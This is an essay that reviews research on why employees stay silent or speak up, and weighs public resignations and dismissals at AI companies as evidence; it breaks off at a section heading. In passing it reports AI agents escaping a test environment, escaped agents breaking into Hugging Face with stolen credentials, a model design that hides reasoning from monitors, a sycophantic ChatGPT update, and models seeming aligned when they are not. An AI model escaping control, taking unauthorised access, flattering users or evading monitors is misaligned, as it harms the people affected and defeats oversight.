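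Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 believed that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. Many had learned caution by watching others. One had heard how the boss answered a colleague's complaint and decided that raising the matter again would only make her look bad. So punishing one person for a warning can also deter others who hear about it from giving their own.

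In their 2000 account of organisational silence, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken described how employees come to share the belief that speaking up is dangerous or useless. Employees talk to each other and watch what happens to those who speak. Their beliefs can spread from one subject to others, so that people stop raising even issues that leaders would have welcomed. Leaders then hear few complaints and may conclude that there are few problems.

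People also bring such beliefs with them from earlier jobs. In 2011, James Detert and Amy Edmondson identified five unspoken rules that many employees apply without checking whether they hold in their current workplace:

- Don't criticise something the boss may have helped create.
- Don't speak without solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss in front of others.
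- Expect speaking up to hurt your career.

In their surveys, these beliefs helped predict silence even after controlling for personality and the working environment. A well-meaning new head of safety may therefore inherit a quiet team. The rule about solid data is especially awkward for safety work, where a researcher may need to say that the data are too weak to support a launch.

Milliken and colleagues interviewed people who had volunteered for a study about speaking to superiors, and who may have had more to say about silence than most people. Their accounts also show only what they expected to happen if they spoke up.

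### What happens to the people who speak

Seibert, Kraimer and Crant (2001), in *What Do Proactive People Do?*, collected data from 180 full-time employees and their supervisors over two years. Voice was associated with slower career progress, while innovation, initiative in managing one's career and knowledge of office politics were each associated with faster salary growth and more promotions.

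The study doesn't establish that voice slowed anyone's career, because the researchers measured voice at the end of the two years over which they counted raises and promotions. Some employees might well have started to complain because they had been passed over.

Experiments can remove that ambiguity. Burris (2012), in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, compared challenging voice, which aims to change a policy or practice, with supportive voice, which defends one. According to the Institute for PR's *Topic: Upward Communication*, Burris began with data from 281 restaurant managers and their supervisors. Employees who defended existing practice got better ratings, and those who challenged it were more often rated poor performers.

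Burris then had 45 MBA students and working professionals play the manager and read about an employee who spoke up in one way or the other. Participants judged the challenger less loyal, more threatening and worse at the job, and were less willing to adopt the challenger's ideas. In a third study, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned how to supply a bookstore chain's new music department. Members who challenged the leader again received lower ratings and less support for their suggestions.

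The restaurant data alone could reflect managers who disliked certain employees and remembered their remarks as challenges. That explanation is less likely for the role-play, since the participants had no history with the employee. But they also had little at stake, while a real manager who ignores a good objection may face consequences later.

A challenge can be a proposal for something new, but a safety researcher's most important messages are usually warnings. Researchers distinguish promotive voice (suggesting improvements) from prohibitive voice (raising concerns about something harmful). Chamberlin, Newton and LePine (2017) pooled the available studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms* and found that promotive voice was associated with better job performance and prohibitive voice with worse.

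Such studies often measure performance by a supervisor's rating, so the pooled result may mean that managers give lower ratings to employees who warn of problems. It may also mean that weaker employees warn more, or that employees in badly run units have more to warn about and less chance to do well. Burris's experiments make the first explanation more believable but don't rule out the others.

Speaking up can also harm employees in ways that ratings don't measure. Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence*, a summary of Morrison's 2023 review of the field, notes that warning makes the speaker more anxious, while making a suggestion makes the speaker prouder.

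Suggestions probably help careers a little, while warnings probably hurt them. Managers mark down both warnings and challenges to their own plans, and a contradicting assessment is often both. These studies are much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in salary or promotions.

### Why some people gain by speaking up

Other studies have linked speaking up to better evaluations and performance. *Expanding our Understanding of Constructive Voice* (Newton, 2018) cites earlier research in which evaluators saw employees who spoke up as more effective. Chamberlin and colleagues likewise found a moderate positive association with performance when they combined all constructive voice, but it disappeared once they accounted for how well people did their assigned tasks and how much they helped in other ways. The original association may only reflect that good employees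 speak up more.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from what researchers count as voice. *An integrative systematic review of employee silence and voice in healthcare* examined 76 studies and found two main scales for measuring voice, each used in six studies. One, from 1998, treats voice as helpful behavior beyond what the job requires. The other measures suggestions and warnings separately. A study that uses the older scale may find that employees benefit from speaking up, mainly because it has measured suggestions.

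Most scales also count how often people speak but not how many subjects they raise. Newton distinguishes "patrolling" (warning about many different problems) from "alarming" (repeating the same warning). Repetition could make managers stop listening or give in to end the discussion. In a field study of 251 employees at an insurance company and a manufacturing plant, Newton found that coworkers' and supervisors' reactions differed by type. This matters for a safety researcher who objects to the same weak test before every launch, because a manager may be tired of hearing about it even though nobody has fixed the test.

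How employees speak up also affects how they are judged. In experiments published in 2012, Steven Whiting and colleagues found that evaluators thought better of speakers who offered a solution, raised the issue early and seemed trustworthy and expert. Safety researchers can't always raise an issue early or offer a solution. Some tests need a nearly finished model, so the results arrive close to the launch, and the only honest solution may be to delay it.

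Sofya Isaakyan and colleagues found that managers were less likely to support ideas that employees raised in front of others, partly because public criticism threatened the manager's image. Diplomatic researchers may therefore prefer to raise an objection in a private conversation rather than in writing. Such a conversation leaves no record, but a concern that a researcher writes into one of Anthropic's Risk Reports has a large audience inside the company.

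Some managers feel more threatened than others. In 2014, Nathanael Fast, Ethan Burris and Caroline Bartel found that managers who doubted their own ability to manage asked for less input and judged an employee who spoke up more harshly. Employees on a safety team may therefore lose more by speaking up to an insecure manager than to an ambitious one. The speaker's rank also matters. About a third of Milliken and colleagues' interviewees mentioned their own inexperience, short tenure or junior position as a reason for silence.

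A manager may also fail to notice that someone has spoken up. In *Speaking Up vs. Being Heard*, Burris, Detert and Romney (2013) compared how much 7,578 subordinates thought they spoke up with how much their 335 managers thought they did. Employees' ratings and involuntary departures depended on whether the employee and manager agreed. So a researcher may think they gave a clear warning while their manager remembers a vague remark near the end of a meeting.

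Friendship with the boss offers employees less protection than one might expect. The University of Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships, study shows* describes research by Charlice Hurst, Ken Kelley and others, which found that employees close to their managers were no more likely to voice concerns, and that their managers were no more likely to welcome those concerns. The researchers had expected these employees to speak up more. The study didn't support the assumption that a team will tell a manager about problems because they are friends.

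### What psychological safety measures

Many companies respond to silence by trying to build psychological safety, a concept popularized by Amy Edmondson's 1999 study of 51 teams at a furniture manufacturer. A team has it when its members share the belief that they can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake, asking for help or raising a difficult problem, without the others punishing them.

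Edmondson measured psychological safety with seven statements, which each team member rated for accuracy. They cover, for example, whether the team holds mistakes against people and whether members can bring up tough issues. Researchers check that members broadly agree before averaging their answers, because an average of five comfortable people and two frightened ones doesn't describe a shared belief.

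Teams with higher scores sought more feedback, discussed errors more and experimented more, and these habits were associated with better performance. The data came from one company, however, and a team that performs well may also find it easier to discuss its mistakes. In an earlier hospital study by Edmondson, units with better teamwork recorded more medication errors, probably because nurses there were more willing to report them. If a safety team's climate improves, its manager should therefore expect to hear about more problems for a while.

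A team can score high on psychological safety and still misjudge how safe it is to speak up. The questions concern the team, while much of the danger to a safety researcher comes from outside it. Members may trust each other completely and have no idea how an executive two levels up will react to a report that threatens a launch. A team's readiness to suggest ideas is also weak evidence that its members would report bad news, because Chamberlin and colleagues found that psychological safety was related to warnings and suggestions to different degrees.

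### How well the findings apply to safety researchers

None of these studies sampled safety researchers at frontier AI companies. The biggest difference is that warning about problems is part of a safety researcher's job. A restaurant employee who criticises a policy is going beyond the job, so the manager can reasonably wonder about the motive, whereas a red-teamer who finds no problems looks lazy. Safety researchers should therefore be penalised less for reporting a failed safeguard, and may even be rewarded for it.

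The protection probably weakens when a researcher goes from reporting the results of an assigned test to questioning a decision. A researcher who reports that "this filter failed in 12% of attacks" is giving the company a result it asked for, but one who says "we should not launch in March" is challenging somebody's plan, and the manager may see that as outside the researcher's role. Evidence from ordinary workplaces is therefore likely to apply better to such objections than to routine findings.

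Safety researchers probably have better outside offers than most of the employees in these studies, but also more equity to lose by leaving. A researcher on a work visa may have fewer job options than others with the same salary.

Moral commitment should make silence harder, but it doesn't guarantee that people will speak up. One of Milliken and colleagues' interviewees, a man in financial services, watched his company push out a coworker. He felt morally obliged to act but did nothing because he feared being fired or falling out of favour. Some of Asch's subjects came to believe that the majority was right but kept disagreeing because they felt obliged to report what they saw. Safety teams probably attract more people like these subjects than restaurants do, though some of them may hold back to preserve their credibility for a later launch, like the honest adviser in Morris's model.

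Self-reports are a further problem in studying what safety team members lose by speaking up. People who conform may underestimate how often they do it, and someone who missed a promotion may blame a warning they gave when the real reason was poor work. An outsider needs dates and documents to check either account.

### Separating fear from futility

Employees who expect a penalty and employees who expect to be ignored both stay silent, but they need different help. Milliken and colleagues compare the choice to ordinary reasoning about expected costs and benefits, while noting that frightened people may overestimate the danger. In a simple version, a researcher speaks up if

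p × B > q × C

where p is the chance that the warning changes the decision, B is how much the change matters to the researcher, q is the chance of a penalty, and C is how much the penalty would hurt. Fear means a high q or C, and futility means a low p. Suppose B is 100 and C is 10:

| Chance of changing the decision | Chance of a penalty | Expected gain | Expected loss | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
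| 5% | 60% | 5 | 6 | Silence |
| 5% | 30% | 5 | 3 | Speaks |
| 10% | 60% | 10 | 6 | Speaks |
| 1% | 30% | 1 | 3 | Silence |

Halving the chance of a penalty is enough to make speaking up worthwhile in the second row, but not in the fourth, where the researcher expects almost no chance of being heard. That researcher needs evidence that objections sometimes change decisions. If the penalty were dismissal, with C at 50 and a 60% chance of losing the job, doubling the chance of success to 10% would not be enough. A strong sense of duty adds a gain that doesn't depend on the result, which is why some people speak even when they expect to lose the argument.

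Some evidence suggests that the two motives work differently. Psych Safety describes a meta-analysis and six-month panel study in which Elad Sherf, Michael Parke and Sofya Isaakyan (2021) found that voice and silence are largely independent. People's belief that they could make a difference was more closely related to how much they spoke, and psychological safety to how much they withheld. A researcher can therefore make ten useful suggestions a month and still hide the one concern that frightens them, so more talk in meetings doesn't mean that people are withholding less.

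*Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* (2025) pooled earlier studies and found that burnout was more strongly associated with silence than with a lack of voice, though most of the evidence concerned emotional exhaustion. *Implicit theories of leadership malleability* (2026) found that people's beliefs about whether leadership characteristics can change predicted whether they spoke up. Someone who thinks an executive will never change has little reason to argue, even when it is safe.

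A manager can get a first indication of why researchers stay silent by asking them what they think would happen after an objection. An answer like "It would follow me around" suggests fear, while "they've already decided" suggests a sense of futility. An unused anonymous channel is harder to interpret, because researchers may doubt that it is anonymous, or they may trust its anonymity but expect nobody to act on what they write.

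## Reading resignations and public disputes as evidence

Outsiders can't sit in on rating meetings, so most of what they know about dissent at AI companies comes from people who resigned, lost their jobs, or criticised their employer under their own names. These accounts often leave out the facts that would show how a company treats dissenting assessments, and the people who go public are an unusual group.

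### What to ask about an account

Five questions help to work out what an account is evidence of:

- What did the person say inside the company, to whom, and when? If someone first raised a concern in a resignation post, the company had no chance to respond to it, well or badly.
- Did it contradict a specific decision? "AI could kill everyone" asks much less of a manager than "this model should not go out on Thursday".
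- What happened to the person afterwards? Outsiders usually hear about a dismissal. They seldom hear about a lower rating or lost access to a model, which may also come months later.
- What does the company say? It may dispute the facts, give another reason for what happened, or talk about something else. Employers also have legitimate reasons to say little about a former employee, so a short reply isn't an admission.
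- Which documents exist? Dated emails, drafts and review comments can show who knew about an objection before a decision. An anonymous source may have read them or may only have heard about them.

A case shows retaliation if the company penalised someone for what they said, which requires evidence both that the penalty happened and that what they said was the reason for it. A case shows disagreement without retaliation if the person objected and was not penalised. Many cases show neither, because outsiders don't know what the person said at work or because the person and the company disagree about why the person left.

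### The people who leave no public trace

Employees who keep quiet don't appear in the news. Neither do employees who object, get a fair hearing and go back to work. If a researcher persuades leadership to postpone a launch, the public may only notice that a model came out in May. Suppose that at each of two companies, 40 researchers conclude over a few years that some launch is a mistake (the numbers are invented):

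| What the 40 researchers do | Company that listens | Company that punishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep quiet | 8 | 34 |
| Object, and are satisfied with the response | 28 | 2 |
| Object, and remain unhappy | 4 | 4 |
| Resign publicly (one of the unhappy four) | 1 | 1 |

Newspapers would report one resignation at each company, and a reader would have no reason to prefer either employer.

A company might produce more public criticism as it becomes more open, much like Edmondson's hospital units, where those with better teamwork recorded more medication errors. So resignation counts are a poor way to compare companies. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Anthropic had largely avoided public rebukes of this kind until September 2026, while OpenAI had received most of them. Anthropic may have handled disagreement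 better, but its staff may also have agreed with its leaders to begin with or had more reason to keep quiet.

There are also few cases. Fortune (2026) described the events of that September as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement at frontier companies since 2023. Reporters and readers favour exits with a striking statement. In February 2026, Tech Brew (2026) found at least four prominent people "loud quitting" within a week, including Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI over its decision to put advertising in ChatGPT.

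Other departures attract less attention. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) listed eight people who had left OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, said their exits had helped to decimate the company's long-term safety researchers. One of the eight was John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, who moved to Anthropic. In a farewell post quoted by Fortune (2024), he said he wanted to concentrate on alignment (making AI behave as its developers intend) and was confident that OpenAI would thrive without him. This may be the whole truth, but a researcher who had lost every argument for a year and wanted to stay on good terms with former colleagues could have written the same post.

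### Google in 2020 and OpenAI in 2024

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, which Google was developing. Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google didn't meet certain conditions. She also emailed an internal group to complain about the company's conduct. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and that parts of her email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager.

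Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had ignored relevant work and arrived too late for proper review. But Gebru had objected to a specific decision, in writing, to the people responsible for it, and Google linked the timing of her exit to a message in which she complained. Her case comes closest in this section to showing retaliation. The two sides still dispute whether she had already resigned, and Google could say it objected to how she complained rather than to what she said.

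Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. The company said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data outside its systems, while press reports said she had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Mitchell had criticised Google publicly, but the company gave a different reason for dismissing her, so the case doesn't establish retaliation. It does illustrate a recurring problem, which is that collecting evidence of mistreatment may break a rule about data and so give the employer a separate reason for dismissal. The Chinese technology site ifanr (2026) reported that OpenAI also cited the handling of sensitive information when it dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026.

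Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 is a simpler case. Leike led the company's alignment work and co-led its Superalignment team with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The team was trying to find ways to control AI much more capable than people. According to Fortune (2024), Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with leadership about the company's core priorities until he reached a breaking point, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

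Leike also made a more specific complaint, that his team had been "struggling for compute." Lawfare sets this beside OpenAI's public pledge to give the team 20% of the company's computing resources. OpenAI's records of who used which chips could confirm or refute the complaint. In a public reply, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had much more to do.

No one has shown that OpenAI retaliated against Leike for disagreeing. A shortage of computing power can end a research programme, just as a dismissal can, but Leike did not say that OpenAI withheld computing power because he had objected. The company may have had other uses for the chips. He moved to Anthropic soon after leaving, so his objections evidently didn't ruin his career. OpenAI dissolved the team almost as soon as he and Sutskever had left, and its remaining members may have had fewer options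 than their well-known leader.

### A dismissal with two explanations

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed "adult mode", a planned version of ChatGPT for mature conversations, including sexual ones, which Altman had announced in October 2025. OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, the company told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She told the Journal that the allegation was "absolutely false". TechSpot adds that the dismissal was reportedly unrelated to any issue she had raised.

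Unlike most public cases, this one involves a specific product and a senior employee who opposed it before launch. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, say that she had raised concerns about child safety and lost her job within weeks of objecting. They are campaigning for stronger legal protection and use her case to argue for it. Even so, they claim only that almost nobody could prove retaliation here, and that this is itself a signal to the people still at the company.

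The timing of the dismissal is weaker evidence than it seems, because part of a product policy chief's job is to object to products. If someone in that post raises a serious objection every month or two, a dismissal for any reason will come within weeks of one. The timing would be stronger evidence if the person had objected only once in five years.

OpenAI's explanation is hard to check too, because the company can't easily publish a discrimination complaint without exposing the person who made it. Both explanations could be partly true, since a company may investigate a genuine complaint more eagerly when it is tired of the person accused. The most useful facts are not public: the date of the complaint, whether the people who decided on the dismissal had been on the other side of the dispute over adult mode, and how OpenAI handled similar complaints from employees about executives who had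 not dissented.

The case therefore shows an objection, a severe penalty and a dispute about whether the two were connected, but it doesn't establish whether the penalty was retaliation. OpenAI employees who hear of the case have no better way than outsiders to settle that dispute, and Milliken and colleagues' interviews suggest that some will become more cautious anyway.

### Robinson's complaint about culture

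David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had led transparency work on the safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). ifanr reports that he also led the drafting of the current *Preparedness Framework*. He had worked at the company for three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

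Robinson probably knew as much as anyone about how OpenAI's safety findings became public documents, and his main complaint wasn't about the rules he had helped to write. He argued that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", that errors do more damage as models become more capable, and that new regulations alone would not be enough. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, which plan slowly and build in layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as calling his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices", but he thought that rushing from launch to launch kept them from taking enough care.

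A spokesperson answered that OpenAI was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. The company also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Robinson could accept every one of these new measures and still think the company was in too much of a hurry.

In Constantin's account, Robinson does not describe trying to stop a particular launch or being penalized for it. So the case shows disagreement without retaliation, but much of the internal record is missing. It would be useful to know whether he told leadership during those 12 launches that the schedule was too tight, and what they answered. If he didn't tell them, it would be even more useful to know why, since he wrote the rules.

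Constantin also reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of its newest Astra model that same week because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. This is an example of researchers' findings overriding a planned launch without anyone having to resign. It doesn't refute Robinson, since a careful organisation might have found the problem sooner.

### Coxon, and the colleagues who agreed with him

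Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, and his posts about it reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, mostly at OpenAI. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". By his account, OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but had talked themselves into racing because they trusted their rivals even less.

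Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon resigned after only four months at Anthropic. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but he worried about what it would do later, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners". He left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, though he still owned equity in OpenAI.

Readers often ask about money in such cases. ifanr reported that after Robinson's essay, some people proposed requiring everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. That information would be useful. Someone who is already rich has less to lose financially by speaking, which helps explain why some people speak only after leaving. Someone who gives up equity to leave is more likely to be sincere. Neither fact shows whether the person is right. Coxon's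 remaining shares don't explain his position very well either, since he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly as Anthropic.

Coxon's case shows disagreement without retaliation. He opposed the direction of the whole industry, but he did not report being penalized or describe objecting to a particular decision and being ignored by Anthropic. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* noted that the company had not responded.

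Two of Anthropic's team leaders did respond, in their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (AI far more capable than any human) and that the company was not clearly on track to find one.

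Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that in general "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said they keep building it partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible developers would otherwise build it first. He works on safety because he hopes to make the worst outcomes less likely.

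More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had already signed Pacing the Frontier, the open letter on slowing AI development, in July 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment. Fortune reports that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, and Nolan later put the total above 1,300. Marks also signed, and said that many staff "desperately want to slow down".

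The signatures on the letter show that worry about the pace of development is widespread among staff, including senior ones, and isn't confined to people who have quit. They don't show retaliation or disagreement with an employer. People who sign alongside their company's founders take little risk, and Asch's experiments suggest that even one ally makes speaking up much easier. In some teams, refusing to sign may have taken more nerve than signing.

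### Whether open alarm means open disagreement

A sceptic could argue that Hubinger's and Marks's posts, even if completely sincere, show almost nothing about how Anthropic treats assessments that contradict its own. Anthropic has said since 2023 that nobody knows how to make powerful AI reliably safe. If its most senior people are also the most worried, an employee who warns of danger is agreeing with them, and a yes man of the kind Prendergast describes would also warn of extinction.

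The posts also didn't challenge any existing plan. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* sets Hubinger's statement beside Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, in which the company judged that its current models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. The two are compatible because the report covers existing models and Hubinger was talking about the next ten years. He would have contradicted the company if he had said that the August report was wrong or that the next model should wait. Marks blamed commercial incentives and a race, which affect everyone at the company, so no particular manager had reason to take offence.

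OpenAI provides a clearer example. Nolan reports that on 28 August, a month after the letter, the company began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. Some of the OpenAI employees who had signed may have told leadership not to start that run, and some may have worked on it. Outsiders don't know whether any of them objected, though they would learn much more about dissent at OpenAI from that than from all 394 signatures.

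There is also a good case that Anthropic tolerates dissent. Hubinger went beyond the usual admission that alignment is unsolved and said that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Anthropic was then preparing to go public at a valuation that Nolan says could approach $2 trillion, and few companies in that position would want the person in charge of alignment to say this. Hubinger and Marks also publicly sided with a man who had just accused Anthropic of irresponsibility. Managers who tolerate that seem unlikely to punish a junior researcher for a critical comment on a draft.

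Their example may also make Anthropic more open, since its staff watched two team leaders agree with a critic and apparently suffer nothing for it. Coxon's evidence also favors the company, because he said he had not seen it compromise safety even though he had no Anthropic equity left to protect and had already denounced it. Four months in pretraining may not have given him much opportunity to see it, however. And if Anthropic does give specific objections a fair hearing, staff would settle most of them internally, so one would not expect to see them in public.

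But we would expect the same absence at a company where nobody dared to object. The posts are good evidence that senior people at Anthropic can speak frankly about AI, and even about the limits of the company's own plans. They are much weaker evidence about whether a new red-teamer could argue for delaying next week's launch. Hubinger has an established reputation and could easily find another job, and his post didn't hold up anyone's work. The red-teamer lacks that reputation and those job prospects, and is asking to delay other people's work. Staff at the same company could be free to discuss the future of AI but less free to question a launch date.

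OpenAI's cancelled launch is better evidence about specific decisions than any of the public statements, but it concerned a model that had failed a test. The harder case is a model that passes its tests while a researcher suspects the tests were too easy. OpenAI described a similar case in May 2025, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. An update that made ChatGPT too eager to please its users had done well in formal evaluations and user trials, but some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later admitted that this was the wrong call. The admission is to its credit, but we would also need to know how the testers fared afterwards to judge how OpenAI treats dissent.

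### Testimony to legislators

Hearings could help with this, since legislators can ask follow-up questions and some can demand documents. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. On 30 September 2026, he testified to a US Senate subcommittee that he had resigned partly because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly and partly so he could speak more freely (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*).

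Most of his testimony was about the dangers of using AI to automate AI research, but he also made a claim that documents could confirm. He said that several groups of AI agents had gone out of control at OpenAI, and that the company had let the outside evaluator METR investigate only one of these incidents, giving it six days on site. He also quoted a recent public statement by Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who works on making models more capable, that models "will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not". So OpenAI too has had an employee warn publicly about AI in general.

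Five days later the New York City Council held a hearing with critics and companies. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) listed Coxon, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, among the scheduled witnesses. In *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, Izaguirre (2026) reported that former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a reckless culture. Coxon said the companies worked like startups that break things and fix them later, and that he thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI.

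The companies' representatives answered that they were focused on safety and open to some regulation. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said that companies should not train models unless they could make "an extremely strong case" for keeping them under human control. That statement is more useful than most corporate assurances because an OpenAI researcher could quote it when a safety case looks weak.

Council Speaker Julie Menin had also invited current and former employees to come forward, confidentially if they preferred. The invitation could reach some of the silent staff whom newspapers miss. It is less likely to reach staff who objected and were satisfied with the response, because they have nothing to report, so even a well-run inquiry may collect too little evidence of what companies do right.

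At the hearing, Menin asked each company to give a number for the risk of catastrophe. Dwyer said she didn't know and that any of the figures people mention would be unacceptable, and Menin called the answer flippant. The Council would have learned more about dissent by asking how often in the past year staff had recommended against a launch, what the company did each time, and how it next rated the people who made the recommendation. Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, was there to testify and could presumably have answered at least part of that.

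## Judging a disputed dismissal at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety and alignment. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, but the three employees say the company used this as a pretext. More is public about this dispute than about Ryan Beiermeister's case because all three have described what OpenAI told them, but the documents that could settle it are still private.

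### From the Hugging Face attack to the dismissals

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Its escaped AI agents had broken in with stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI let METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. Korbak was METR's technical contact, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. METR published a detailed report in late August.

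On 1 September, the technology news site The Information published an article about Astra. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says Astra reportedly uses a design that improves performance but makes its reasoning steps less visible to people. Safety researchers check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, for signs of dangerous intentions, and they call a model monitorable if this works. OpenAI reportedly treated The Information's article as a possible leak and tried to find the source.

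Later that month, OpenAI's security staff called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, says some of them had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher. The chats were on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that OpenAI considered unapproved. Free Press Journal adds that the company suspected the three of passing him details of its model designs.

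OpenAI dismissed them on 1 October. They published their open letter on 8 October, and OpenAI answered in public the next day.

### What the three researchers say

Korbak had co-written OpenAI's safety strategy and worked on finding out why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports his account that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. The only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR. In a post quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he says that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He responds that talking to METR was his job. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues say the investigation had no precedent, so OpenAI was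 still developing its policies while he was trying to follow them.

Balesni worked on alignment tests and monitorability. He says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. He was then trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, which he could hardly do without talking to outsiders. According to the letter, he discussed this work with board members and top executives, checked in with his reporting line and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

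Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases and coined the term "pacing", which the organisers of the July open letter took up. She says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not. She also says that the executive's messages appeared in her own inbox with nothing to show whose they were, and that she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive one.

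All three deny being The Information's source. They say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree to limit unmonitorable designs. They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

In their letter, the three flatly deny the leak but are less firm about whether they broke any rules. They say only that they do not "believe" they went beyond the mandates of their jobs, and that Korbak "did his best" to handle the investigation with care. This wording leaves open the possibility that they broke a rule in good faith. Honest people who were unsure of the rules might well write this way, but so might guilty people who had good legal advice.

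### OpenAI's case

In its first statement, OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The company also described a pattern of misconduct. In a post on 9 October, it said they had violated "clear policies", called this a "significant breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

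OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. If that is right, the letter addresses only part of the case against them, and even a complete defence of Korbak's dealings with METR would leave the other violations unexplained. But the three can't respond to alleged violations that nobody has described to them. Balesni has invited the company to write to them with any specific concerns, but says he doesn't expect it to.

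Describing the information in public might disclose it, but OpenAI could still have given each of the three a private written account of what they had done wrong.

The letter ends with three recommendations. OpenAI should keep the promise Altman made on 12 September to let outside safety auditors work inside the company, and it should preserve the monitorability of its most capable models. It should also publicly reaffirm that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations. In a memo on 7 October, an unnamed OpenAI research leader told staff that the company "strongly" agreed with these recommendations and does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

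Agreeing to the first recommendation was easy for OpenAI, since Altman had already made the promise. The second could be much more difficult to accept. The three want AI companies to stop pursuing developments that make models harder to monitor, for as long as the companies rely on monitoring for safety. If The Information described Astra correctly, OpenAI had recently built such a model.

This is also where the researchers' views came closest to a contradicting assessment. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) says the researchers had been fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and open to outsiders. But the letter quotes a public statement by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that monitorability is fragile and getting worse, so leadership shared their general worry. Outsiders don't know whether any of the three told leadership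 that Astra's design was a mistake.

### Testing the rival explanations

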